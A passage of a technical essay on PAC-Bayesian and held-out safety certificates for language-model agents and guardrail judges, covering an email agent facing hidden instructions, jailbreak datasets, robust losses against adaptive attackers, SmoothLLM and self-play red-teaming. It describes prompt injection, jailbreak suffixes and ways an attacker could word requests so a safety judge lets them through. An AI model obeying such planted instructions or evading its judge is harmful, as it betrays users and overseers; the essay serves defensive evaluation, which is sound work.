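Each gap equals the bound's penalty, because the student's accuracy here is the empirical accuracy that enters the bound. The gaps therefore do not measure how closely the bounds track performance on new tasks. The gap in mathematics would be 10.9 points even if the student did much worse on new problems.

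In an ablation, Zhu and colleagues trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and the bound fell by 15 points on average. A standard LoRA adapter of rank 1 on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. With a rank-1 adapter on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, the bounds were slightly above random guessing but below what that base model achieved without an adapter.

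The database task comes closest to an agent's work. The model receives a question in ordinary English and has to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, that returns the right result. It can first take up to five turns to send exploratory queries and read the replies. Like the email agent, it acts, reads the reply and then acts again, and each whole episode counts as one observation.

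The paper gives a bound of 56% for this task, compared with a measured 64% for the student and 4% for the base model. Zhu and colleagues describe these figures as accuracies, but they come from a calculation for the three-level training reward, which runs from −1 to 1. By their formula, the gap between the student's measured score and the bound should be about 6 points for accuracy or 12 for the reward, yet the reported gap is 8. The improvement over the base model is too large for this discrepancy to matter much, but the exact bound is doubtful.

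What the sample represents is a more serious question, as it was for the scenarios built from 50 email templates. The 2.5 million questions are synthetic and cover 16,583 databases, with about 153 questions for each. They are a reasonable sample if the deployed model will answer new questions about the same databases. But if it will work on a customer's own database, the databases are the sample, and n is 16,583. The main part of the penalty then grows from about 3 points to about 41, and an accuracy of 64% supports a lower limit of only about 20%.

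### Judging other models' answers

Lamb and colleagues certified judges, which suit this method better because they give one short verdict per input. Their judges read a prompt and another model's response and decide whether the exchange breaks a safety policy. The study covered four benchmarks and five guardrail models from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It bounded two losses for each model on each benchmark, giving 40 cases. One loss was the rate of wrong verdicts, and the other was the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label of 0 or 1.

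Plain LoRA's certificates were vacuous in all 40 cases, even with 300,567 examples, because its compressed adapters took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. LoRA-GT, the variant with a single scale for the whole model, gave the tightest certificate each time. LoRA-XS, which trains a small square matrix inside each weight matrix, fell in between. The table gives the range over the five models for wrong verdicts, after rounding the adapters.

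| Benchmark | Examples n | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-XS certificate | LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 96.1–99.6% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 88.5–96.5% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 31.5–39.7% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 21.3–24.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

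The length of the adapter file affected the certificate more than the size of the model did. In 39 of the 40 cases, ranking the adapter types by file length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate. The best level of compression depended on the sample size. On average, two bits per number gave the best LoRA-GT certificates on the two small benchmarks, and four bits gave the best on the two large ones. With a large sample, saving a few bytes hardly lowers the penalty, but coarser rounding still causes errors.

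For Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest Llama model in the study, the LoRA-GT judge had a test error of 21.3% on BeaverTails and a certificate of 22.6%. On Egida, its test error was 20.4% and its certificate was 39.4% (39.5% in the main results, which account for the choice of settings slightly differently). The gap between test error and certificate is wider on Egida mostly because the sample is smaller. A certificate of 39.4% is also quite easy to reach. An unchanged guardrail model, with a KL divergence of zero, could have misjudged 33% of the 792 Egida examples used for the certificate and still received the same one.

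A judge that answers "50%" to every question has a Brier loss of 0.25 on any data. On the small benchmarks, all five Brier certificates for Egida (0.307 to 0.337) and one of the five for OpenAI Moderation are higher than this, and so weaker. These six are vacuous by the standard that a bound should improve on what is known without data, although Lamb and colleagues count them as non-vacuous. All ten Brier certificates on the two larger benchmarks are below 0.25.

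Egida is the benchmark closest to this topic because it consists of jailbreak attempts, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. Ten open-weight models produced the responses, and five people labelled each one. As Lamb and colleagues point out, the theorem does not restrict what the examples contain, so a certified distribution may be full of attacks. But these attacks targeted the ten models, and the judge only read the records afterwards. The certificate would therefore not cover an attacker who words a request so that the judge lets it through.

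The loss also weights a false alarm and a missed unsafe response equally. If unsafe responses make up 30% of the cases, a judge could miss all of them and still satisfy a limit of 39.4%. An operator who relies on the judge to block unsafe output would need a separate certificate for misses, computed from only the smaller set of unsafe examples.

### Does ordinary LoRA get a useful bound?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, appears to contradict the result that bounds for plain LoRA are always vacuous. It reports non-vacuous bounds of 0.918, 0.873 and 0.822 for rank-16 LoRA adapters trained on the instruction dataset Alpaca, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters respectively. On this scale, 1 is random guessing.

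Those three figures count tokens as observations. When the thesis counts documents, the limits are 1.148, 1.117 and 1.071, so all three are vacuous, consistent with Lamb and colleagues' finding. Counting tokens requires an argument that accounts for the dependence between them. The martingale argument is one example, but it covers only contexts seen in training.

The losses differ too. Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, as Guo does, makes sense for the logarithmic loss on next tokens. On that scale, a limit of 0.918 allows a model to be as uncertain as one choosing among 20,000 equally likely tokens. In the GPT-2 study tabulated above, LoRA alone had a non-vacuous bound of 13.09 bits on the logarithmic loss but a vacuous bound of 100% on wrong next tokens. A non-vacuous bound on the logarithmic loss therefore does not imply one on wrong next tokens, and still less one on wrong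 verdicts or obeyed instructions.

The thesis's theorem also uses a Gaussian posterior, so it covers an adapter with random noise added to its weights, whereas Lamb and colleagues certify a single adapter without added noise. Noise can make the divergence much smaller, so a noisy rank-16 adapter could in principle get a useful bound on wrong verdicts, but neither work reports one.

Some of the numbers in the thesis need correcting. It puts the logarithm of the vocabulary size at 10.8, which fits GPT-2, but Llama-2's 32,000 tokens give 10.4. Using 10.4 raises the limit for the 7-billion-parameter model from 0.918 to about 0.96, still below 1. A worked example contains a larger error. For an assistant trained on 2,000 regulatory documents, Guo takes the square root of r(d + k)/N, with rank r = 16, matrix dimensions d + k = 8,192 and N = 2,000, and reports 0.18. The correct value is 8.1. The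 theorem also includes the number of adapted matrices under the root, which is 64 for this model and raises the result to 65. Unless the omitted constants are tiny, the certificate of this assistant's safety is vacuous.

### What a held-out test would give

All these bounds pay for the search. A developer who freezes the policy and then draws new scenarios has nothing to pay for. The prior can put all its weight on the frozen policy, the posterior is the same, and KL(Q||P) is zero. The term ln(2√n) also disappears, because the bound no longer has to hold for many policies at once. What remains is a standard tail bound for one policy, which Lamb and colleagues use for comparison:

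kl(r, R) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

For an email agent that fails in 200 of 10,000 held-out episodes, the right-hand side is 3.0/10,000 and the limit is 2.4%, half the 4.8% limit for a divergence of 100 nats. An exact binomial calculation lowers the held-out limit to about 2.25%.

If the agent never fails in n held-out episodes, the binary divergence is kl(0, R) = −ln(1 − R), and the formula gives an upper limit on the risk of R = 1 − δ^(1/n). For δ = 0.05, this is very nearly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 10,000 episodes, the limit is 0.03%. Certifying a risk below 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure, and a risk below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

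The developer need not hold out many episodes to match the PAC-Bayesian limit. At equal failure rates, the two limits coincide when the held-out share of the sample is

ln(1/δ) / (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ))

For the email agent, this fraction is 3.0/108.3, or 2.8%. About 280 held-out episodes therefore give the same 4.8% bound as the PAC-Bayesian calculation does with all 10,000 episodes and a divergence of 100 nats. Holding out 1,000 episodes lowers the bound to 3.3%, and the developer could still tune on the other 9,000.

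Lamb and colleagues made this comparison with real judges, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. At small fractions, the PAC-Bayesian certificates were tighter on every benchmark, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. But 1% of Egida is only eight examples, so a loose held-out bound is expected there. Held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates at around 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation and at around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within three points of each other.

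Their published test errors allow a more direct comparison. The table applies the held-out formula to Llama Guard 3 1B on each benchmark's test split, which was not used in training. The last column is for plain LoRA. The study reports plain LoRA's lowest test error across six settings, so the values in that column also include a correction for choosing the best of the six.

| Benchmark | Test examples | LoRA-GT, PAC-Bayesian | LoRA-GT, held-out | Plain LoRA, held-out |
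|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 196 | 39.4% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 336 | 30.5% | 25.9% | 17.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,925 | 32.2% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| BeaverTails | 33,396 | 22.6% | 21.9% | 15.2% |

The held-out limit is lower in every row, and on Egida it uses just 196 examples. Adding those 196 to the 792 in the PAC-Bayesian sample would lower the certificate by only about two points. The last column matters more to an operator because plain LoRA makes the better judge, and 196 test examples are enough to certify it at half the limit of LoRA-GT. An operator who required a PAC-Bayesian certificate would deploy a judge that makes almost twice as many mistakes.

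The same applies to reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 64 prompts each, so one training run used at most 12,800 prompts. They tried three learning rates for the teacher and the student, so all the runs together used fewer than 77,000 prompts, even if none were repeated. In the smallest domain, more than 360,000 prompts had no influence on the adapter and could have served as a held-out set. With 4,096 of these prompts and 64 runs per prompt, the paper's own bound for a policy chosen beforehand has a penalty of 2.4 points, compared with 6 to 11 for the certificates.

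Zhu and colleagues included that bound to test each student on the three domains it had not trained on. The bounds were non-vacuous for all twelve combinations of student and domain, and nine were above the base model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics gained most, with a bound on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. For the student trained on database queries, the bound on mathematics was 4 points below the base model's accuracy.

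### When the PAC-Bayesian bound is worth computing

Lamb and colleagues justify their method by the scarcity of safety labels, but this argument holds only if the divergence is also small. Suppose experts write 300 attack scenarios for the email agent, and the developer picks one of five system prompts listed in advance. For a choice from a fixed list, a union bound gives kl(r, R) ≤ (ln 5 + ln(1/δ))/300, so an observed failure rate of 2% gives an upper limit of 5.5% on the true rate. Choosing on 150 scenarios and testing on the other 150 gives a limit of 6.2% at the same observed rate, and the choice is less reliable because it uses half the data. With 20 prompts on the list, the two methods give the same limit. With a divergence of 100 nats, the limit from all 300 scenarios is 35%, and holding out half is far better.

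A stronger reason is that developers select versions on the same data they test on. A held-out set gives its full benefit only once, but in practice a developer who sees a disappointing result changes the prompt and tests again on the same scenarios. If 20 versions existed before the first test, dividing δ by 20 restores validity. With 1,000 held-out episodes, this raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.3% to 3.9% for a version that failed in 2% of them. The corrected limit is a PAC-Bayesian bound with a uniform prior over the 20 versions.

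Versions written in response to earlier results are harder to handle, but the same reasoning works if the developer limits what they learn from the test. Suppose the developer consults the held-out set ten times and learns only whether each version passed. Ten pass-or-fail results have at most 1,024 possible sequences, so the process can produce at most 1,024 final policies. Adding a term of ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, to the bound covers them all, and the limit becomes 4.6%. Once the developer reads the failed episodes, the number of possible policies is so large that this correction is useless. The set is then training data, and the only valid options are to test on new scenarios or to use a bound based on the final policy's description length.

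New scenarios are not always available. A hospital may have a few hundred labelled incidents and no way to collect more, or a team may inherit a policy already tuned on all the available data. A PAC-Bayesian bound still applies in these cases, provided the prior is independent of the data. When both methods are available, a developer can assign half of δ to each method and report the smaller of the two limits. For 1,000 held-out episodes with 2% failures, halving δ raises the held-out limit by only about 0.2 percentage points.

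A PAC-Bayesian bound can also help explain why a policy works on new cases. The held-out formula contains only the error rate and the number of examples, so an adapter of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same limit if their test error is the same. The PAC-Bayesian bound also includes the description length, which limits how much the adapter can have memorised. An arbitrary list of 792 safe-or-unsafe labels takes 792 bits to store, so an adapter of 80 bits cannot have memorised it. If the judge's outputs still match most of the labels, the adapter, together with what the base model had already learned, must have captured some regularity that also applies to new examples. Lotfi and colleagues used their bounds this way when they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. The bound on wrong next tokens became vacuous, which suggests that word order accounts for much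 of what the model could learn and compress.

The theory does not explain why plain LoRA adapters, which take up to 28 million bits, have lower test errors than LoRA-GT on every benchmark. Lamb and colleagues also compared choosing a LoRA-GT configuration by its certificate with choosing it by its error on a 10% validation split. The judges chosen by certificate had an average test error of 21.7%, compared with 20.9% for those chosen by validation error, so a tighter certificate did not identify a better judge. On Egida, the judge with the better certificate had a certified limit of 39.4%, compared with 56.8% for the other, but its held-out limit on the 196 test examples was worse, at 28.0% compared with 24.0%.

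None of these five works certifies an agent under attack. The database agent of Zhu and colleagues acts over several turns, but its databases contain no planted instructions. The Egida judge of Lamb and colleagues reads real attacks only after they are complete, and it takes no actions. For the email agent, a held-out test on 10,000 scenarios with hidden instructions would give a limit of 2.4%. That limit would hold only if attackers kept writing the same kind of mail whatever the agent did.

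## Putting the attacker into the bound

The held-out limit of 2.4% applies to hidden instructions written without regard to how this agent would react. A real attacker can pick the wording that works best against the agent. To cover such an attacker, the developer changes the loss but not the theorem.

### The robust loss

For each scenario x, the developer states a set A(x) of possible attacks, for example 20 hidden instructions that could go into one of the emails. The robust loss is the worst loss over that set:

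ℓ_rob(π, x) = max over a in A(x) of ℓ(π, x, a)

The robust loss equals 1 if at least one attack in the set makes the agent fail in the scenario, and 0 otherwise. The robust risk R_rob is the expected robust loss over new scenarios, and r_rob is the average over the sample.

McAllester's bound applies to this loss unchanged. The scenarios are still independent draws, and the maximum of several numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1. Different policies may have different worst attacks, but the maximum is part of the loss, so each policy's robust loss is still a fixed function of the scenario. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q therefore satisfies

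kl(r_rob(Q), R_rob(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The number of attacks does not appear in the formula, so adding attacks leaves the penalty unchanged and raises the bound only by giving the agent more ways to fail. The sample size n is still the number of scenarios, so testing 20 attacks on each of 10,000 scenarios takes 200,000 episodes but gives n = 10,000.

The robust risk takes the maximum over attacks in each scenario, then averages over scenarios. A developer who tests 20 attacks and reports the agent's failure rate under the most successful one has averaged first and then taken the maximum, which describes an attacker who must use the same text in every scenario. If each attack works in 2% of scenarios, the developer reports 2%. The robust risk could be 2%, if all the attacks work in the same scenarios, or as high as 40%, if no two attacks work in the same scenario.

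Token sampling raises the same issue. Suppose the agent obeys each of ten attacks with 2% probability, independently in each run. An attacker with one try succeeds 2% of the time, but a developer who runs all ten attacks and records a failure if any works will record one in 18% of scenarios. The certificate is valid but pessimistic, because an average of maxima is never below the maximum of the averages. The developer can bring the figure down towards 2%, without making it too low, by running each attack several times and recording the highest failure rate.

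### Attack searches give a lower limit

The developer can compute the maximum exactly for 20 attacks, but not for text in general, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 tokens. In practice, people or programs search for an attack that works. If they find one, the robust loss in that scenario is 1. If they don't, the agent may be safe or the search may have missed an attack that works. The agent's failure rate under a search is therefore a lower limit on r_rob, but the certificate needs an upper limit.

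Suppose a search finds working attacks in 2% of the email agent's scenarios, while an exhaustive search would find them in 10%. The developer would report a limit of 4.8% for an agent whose robust risk is about 10%, and a larger sample would not reveal the mistake. Xiao, Sun and Luo make the same point about image classifiers (*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, 2023). They describe AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, as an attempt to estimate the robust risk closely from below, and conclude that a bound against any single attack gives a limited guarantee.

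A search can still support a narrower certificate. If the developer fixes the search program in advance and restarts it for every scenario, then the program's success against the agent is a loss between 0 and 1, and the bound applies to it. The program may query the agent during the search. The certificate covers only attacks by that program, and a better program may succeed more often.

### Three valid certificates for the email agent

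Suppose the developer has 20 attack templates, and tuning has moved the posterior 100 nats from the prior.

One option is for the developer to run every template on the list against each scenario, stopping when one succeeds. If 6% of scenarios have at least one successful template, the binary KL form gives a limit of 10.1%. This covers an attacker who knows the agent perfectly and picks the best template each time, but not one who writes a new one. The developer must settle the list before the test, since dropping a template after seeing it succeed would change the loss.

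A fixed random attacker takes less compute. For each scenario, a program picks one of the 20 templates uniformly at random, and the scenario and template together form one data point. If 2% of these episodes fail, the upper bound is again 4.8%, but it covers only the average attack. If any template works on a scenario, the program has at least a 1/20 chance of picking one that does, so the robust risk is at most 20 times the average risk. Here that gives a bound of 96%, which is too weak to be useful.

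The third option is a mathematical proof that no attack in a large set, including attacks nobody has tried, can change the outcome in a given scenario. The developer counts every scenario without such a proof as a failure. If 70% of scenarios have a proof, the recorded failure rate is 30% and the limit is 37.0%.

| Method | Episodes needed | Recorded failures | Binary KL limit | Attacks covered |
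|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | 10,000 | 2% | 4.8% | The average of the 20 |
| Whole list | Up to 200,000 | 6% | 10.1% | The worst of the 20 |
| Proof | Depends on the method | 30% | 37.0% | The worst in the proven set |

The 37.0% may be far above the true robust risk, because it includes every case the proof failed to settle. Most research on adversarial PAC-Bayesian bounds either certifies robustness against a random attacker or develops better proofs, and nearly all of it concerns images.

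### Averaged and averaged-maximum risks

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, took the random-attacker route. An attack in their setting is a small change to an image's pixels, called a perturbation. Their averaged adversarial risk draws one perturbation for each image, from a distribution that may depend on the image. Their averaged-maximum risk draws k perturbations and records a failure if at least one of them fools the classifier. They prove that

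averaged risk ≤ averaged-maximum risk ≤ robust risk

and that the middle quantity cannot fall as k grows. An upper limit on either of the first two therefore puts no upper limit on the robust risk. If only one perturbation in 1,000 fools the classifier on some image, a single draw finds it 0.1% of the time and 100 draws find it 9.5% of the time.

The averaged risk and the robust risk differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of randomly perturbed images and worst-case ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Computing it requires knowing the worst perturbations, which is the original problem. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, consider the distance very hard to estimate in practice.

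The penalty in Viallard and colleagues' bound depends on the number of original images, not the number of perturbed copies. They call this surprising, but the same is true of agents, where repeated runs of one email scenario do not increase n.

Their classifier is a weighted vote of decision trees, so they also had to choose whether to take the maximum over perturbations before or after averaging over trees. The first version of the bound takes each tree's loss on its own worst perturbation and then averages the losses, which requires a calculation for every tree and every perturbation. The second version needs less computation. It uses the perturbation that is worst for the vote as a whole and adds a term, which can be large, for how much the trees disagree about which perturbation is worst. For telling handwritten ones from sevens, with adversarial training and trees that output real numbers,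 the second version gave a limit of 139% and the first gave 13.6%. With trees that output only a yes or no, the limits were 14.3% and 13.7%.

For the averaged risk, the same yes-or-no trees had a test error of 2.1% and a bound of 6.5%. Without a defence, the error was 26.3% and the bound 57.7%. Viallard and colleagues made the perturbations by attacking the vote under the prior with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, and then adding random noise. Attacking the prior keeps the distribution of perturbations independent of the posterior, as the theorem requires, but the perturbations then target a model other than the final one.

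Plain PGD made the undefended classifier misclassify 24.5% of test images, compared with 26.3% for PGD with added noise. The robust risk cannot be below the averaged risk, so plain PGD probably failed to find the worst perturbation for some images, although the noise also makes the perturbations slightly larger.

### Proving a limit by smoothing

Mustafa and colleagues obtained a genuine upper limit with randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the most common answer. If an attacker moves the image by a distance of at most R, the noisy copies before and after the attack still overlap heavily, so p cannot change much. Precisely, the quantity Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most R/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution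 function. The answer therefore stays the same if

Φ⁻¹(p) ≥ R/σ

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so no attack of size up to 0.64 can change the answer. With p = 0.6, that limit falls to 0.13.

Mustafa and colleagues then replace the robust loss with a substitute, which equals the ordinary loss if the image passes the test above and 1 otherwise. Because the substitute is never below the robust loss, the Seeger–Langford bound on its risk also bounds the robust risk. In practice, they estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies and the average over Q from a finite number of sampled networks. Both estimates can be wrong, so the certificate has two failure probabilities in addition to δ.

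They computed non-vacuous bounds for a 4.8-million-parameter network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a 41-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). The bounds were only slightly above the smoothed networks' certified failure rates on held-out images. Training and certifying on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs. When the prior was chosen without data, the network did no better than random guessing.

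In another experiment on CIFAR-10, the certified failure rates of smoothed networks were consistently lower than those of unsmoothed networks under PGD. This is convincing evidence for smoothing, because it compares an upper limit on the worst-case failure rate of the smoothed networks with a lower limit on that of the unsmoothed ones.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add Gaussian noise to both the network's weights and the image, then take a majority vote over the resulting predictions. Their bound limits the risk under any attack within a certified radius. It uses only the vote's errors on unattacked images, so computing it requires no search for attacks. Both the bound and the radius depend on the network's spectral norms.

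### Spectral norms and linear models

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Xiao and colleagues use it to certify a single network with fixed weights. They center a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights and require that the noise rarely changes the robust margin much. The robust margin is the smallest lead the correct class has over the other classes on any input the attacker can produce. In a network with many layers, a small change in the weights can grow by a factor of up to the product of the spectral norms, so the noise's standard deviation σ must be inversely proportional to that product. Because the Gaussian KL divergence has σ² in its denominator, it grows with the square of the product.

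The main obstacle was that changing the weights also changes the worst attack. Xiao and colleagues get around this by comparing margins at two inputs. Let g(x) and g′(x) be a network's margins before and after the change, and let x₁ and x₂ be the attacked inputs that minimize g and g′ respectively. The minimum of g is at most g(x₂), and the minimum of g′ is at most g′(x₁), so the two minima differ by no more than g and g′ differ at one of these points. A limit on how much changing the weights can change ordinary margins therefore gives the same kind of limit for robust margins.

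The resulting bounds are far too large to use. If 20 layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the squared product is about 10¹², and Xiao and colleagues report bounds above 10⁹ on CIFAR-10 for a risk that cannot exceed 1. Going from noisy weights to a single network loosens the bound considerably even before the norms are included. Their general lemma has the penalty 4√((KL(Q||P) + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)), which is 43 percentage points for the email agent at 100 nats, compared with 7.4 under McAllester's bound. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) continues this line of work and again has to control how the robust margin changes with the weights.

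For a linear model, the worst attack has a formula, so no search is necessary. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, study predictions of the form θ·x, where an attacker can move x by a distance of at most ε. The worst attack moves x along θ, in whichever direction increases the error, and adds ε times the length of θ to the error. If θ = (3, 4), its length is 5. With an error of 1 and ε = 0.1, the attack raises the error to 1.5 and the squared error from 1 to 2.25.

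Putting this robust loss into the exponential formula for the posterior gives a distribution that favours shorter θ. On seven datasets, this posterior had a lower loss under attack than the ordinary Bayesian posterior, but the differences were small, for example 1.218 against 1.254 on an abalone dataset. Squared error has no upper limit, so the certificates need further assumptions about the data and a sufficiently narrow prior. They also contain a term that does not shrink as the sample grows.

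### What fails for text

The smoothing proof assumes that Gaussian noise can be added to the input and that an attacker can move the input only a short distance. Neither assumption holds for an email. A developer could instead add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the distance the proof allows would usually be too small to reach any other sentence, and an attacker can replace whole paragraphs. The formula for linear regression doesn't apply either, because an agent's actions are not a linear function of its email.

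The averaged and averaged-maximum risks do carry over, because they make sense for any distribution over attacks, including one defined by a program that writes hidden instructions. Xiao and colleagues also extend their argument about minima to arbitrary attack sets, requiring only that the attacked inputs have a limited size. But their bound includes the robust margin loss on the sample, so computing it would still require finding the worst email for every scenario.

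SmoothLLM, a defence that Alexander Robey and colleagues published in 2023, adapts smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's replies. It targets jailbreaks that append a strange-looking string, or suffix, to a harmful request. The original certificate assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning it always fails once k or more of its characters change.

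Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption on two models with seven billion parameters in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025). The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve was 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that a suffix with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. According to the curve, k = 6 is enough for ε = 0.05.

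In the example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. At least six of these fall in the suffix with probability 97.8%, so a single copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 · 0.978, or 92.9%. If the copies are independent, a majority of three defeat the attack with probability at least 98.6%, and at least half of ten do so with probability above 99.99%.

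The last step requires ε to hold for each suffix separately, but the measured success rate is an average over many prompts. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any change and the rest never survive six changes. The average is still 5%, but voting doesn't help against the suffixes that always survive, so the defence stops about 95% of attacks however many copies it makes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume the attacker cannot adapt the suffix to the random changes, and they warn that the fitted curves may not hold for other attacks and models.

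The assumption fits hidden instructions in email particularly badly, because a plain English sentence usually remains readable after a few typing errors. There may be no k for which ε is small. A developer can still wrap the agent in SmoothLLM and test the result as a new policy, counting the character changes as outside noise. The ordinary bound then covers the attacks in the sample without an assumption about suffixes.

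### Drawing the policy at random as a defence

The Gibbs policy's randomness might make it harder to attack. Suppose policy A fails only when an email contains trigger a, policy B fails only on trigger b, and Q gives each a weight of 1/2. The attacker may use one trigger per email. How often the attack succeeds depends on whether the attacker chooses before or after learning the draw:

Attacker knows only Q: max over attacks of (average over policies of ℓ) = 1/2

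Attacker sees the draw: average over policies of (max over attacks of ℓ) = 1

An attacker who knows only Q has to guess which policy is running and succeeds half the time, while one who sees the draw picks the matching trigger and always succeeds. A single policy known to the attacker would also always fail, so randomising helps only while the draw stays secret. An operator who draws a policy once and keeps it gives the attacker time to find out which one it is, and recognisably different writing styles can also reveal it.

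The robust bound at the start of this section takes the maximum separately for each policy and then averages over Q, so it covers an attacker who sees the draw. It also holds for an attacker who does not, but it is no lower when the draw is secret. To get a lower limit in that case, the developer can treat each mixture as a single randomised policy, list 1,000 mixtures before the test and choose one afterwards. The loss in each scenario is then the highest average failure rate that any one attack achieves against the mixture. With the two triggers and 10,000 scenarios, the binary form gives a limit of about 53% for this loss, whereas the robust bound gives 100%.

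The example also depends on each email containing only one trigger. If an email can contain both triggers, and neither interferes with the other, the attacker succeeds every time without knowing which policy was drawn. An email has much more room for such combinations than a small pixel change does. Randomising does nothing against an attack that works on both policies, and policies built on the same base model are likely to share some weaknesses.

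When the attacker does see the draw, randomising can make things worse. Mustafa and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with Gaussian noise on its weights. An attacker who may move the input by ε can lower the classifier's score by ε times the length of the weight vector, and noise makes the vector longer on average. For example, if the vector has 100 entries and length 5, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry raises its typical length to about 11, so the attacker can lower the score by more than twice as much.

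### Adversarial training and self-play

Adversarial training trains the agent on attacks that succeed against it. PAC-Bayesian bounds allow any training method, so adversarial training can lower r_rob without invalidating the bound. The theorem restricts only which attacks may go into the final calculation.

Self-play takes adversarial training further by letting the attacker learn too. Jaques (2025) argued in a November talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, that this could lead towards provably safe models. The underlying paper, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), sets up a game in which one language model plays both sides. The model rewrites a request as the attacker and replies to it as the defender, and a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores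 −1, a safe reply scores at least 0 and a refusal scores exactly 0. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The paper proves by contradiction that the defender is safe at equilibrium. If the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and force a score of −1, so the equilibrium score would have to be −1 as well. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores 0, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. The equilibrium defender therefore replies safely to every prompt, including prompts that never came up in training.

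This theorem covers far more than a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits only an average over scenarios, but it applies only if training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Checking whether a trained defender is at an equilibrium would mean finding the best attack against it, and no search can be sure to find that attack. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, which makes mistakes.

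The proof also treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its replies. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the expected score for each prompt is at least 0. It does not rule out a defender that gives an unsafe reply (score −1) 40% of the time and a reply scoring 1 otherwise, because that defender's expected score is 0.2.

The other limit concerns refusals. The game used in training penalises refusing harmless requests, and Liu and colleagues account for this by restricting the defender to policies that answer them. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this restriction excludes, so it does not support their claim that the theorem still applies unchanged. Repairing the proof requires a defender that answers harmless requests and is still safe against the equilibrium attacker. It is an open question whether a given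 language model can learn to be such a defender.

The experiments show real improvement, but attacks that adapt to the model still worked often. The reductions of up to 95% that Jaques reports are on the easier tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful replies to plain harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Among the adaptive attacks, X-Teaming, which plans over several turns, succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 76% of the time before self-play and 66% after. The success rate of PAIR, which keeps rewording a single prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.

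### Why attacks from self-play are not a valid sample

Self-play produces thousands of attacks with recorded outcomes, but they can't be used as the sample in the bound. In Liu and colleagues' training, the current model writes the attacks at every step. Later attacks depend on how the model changed in response to earlier ones, so they are neither independent nor from one distribution. The attacks also depend on the policy the developer ends up with, which the proof does not allow.

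The error can be large. In the experiments, the defender's rate of harmless replies to its own attacker levelled off near 100%, but after self-play Qwen2.5-14B still gave harmful replies to 37% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection. If an email agent resisted all of the last 10,000 attacks from its training partner, the binary form at 100 nats would limit its failure rate to 1.1%. That limit could hold for the partner's latest attacks but be far too low for attacks from anyone else.

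Training a defender on a fixed set of attacks can leave it vulnerable to other attacks. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the 14B model only as a defender, on attacks from a fixed dataset. Defenders trained this way quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks, but this 14B version failed on 51% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 27% for the matching self-play version.

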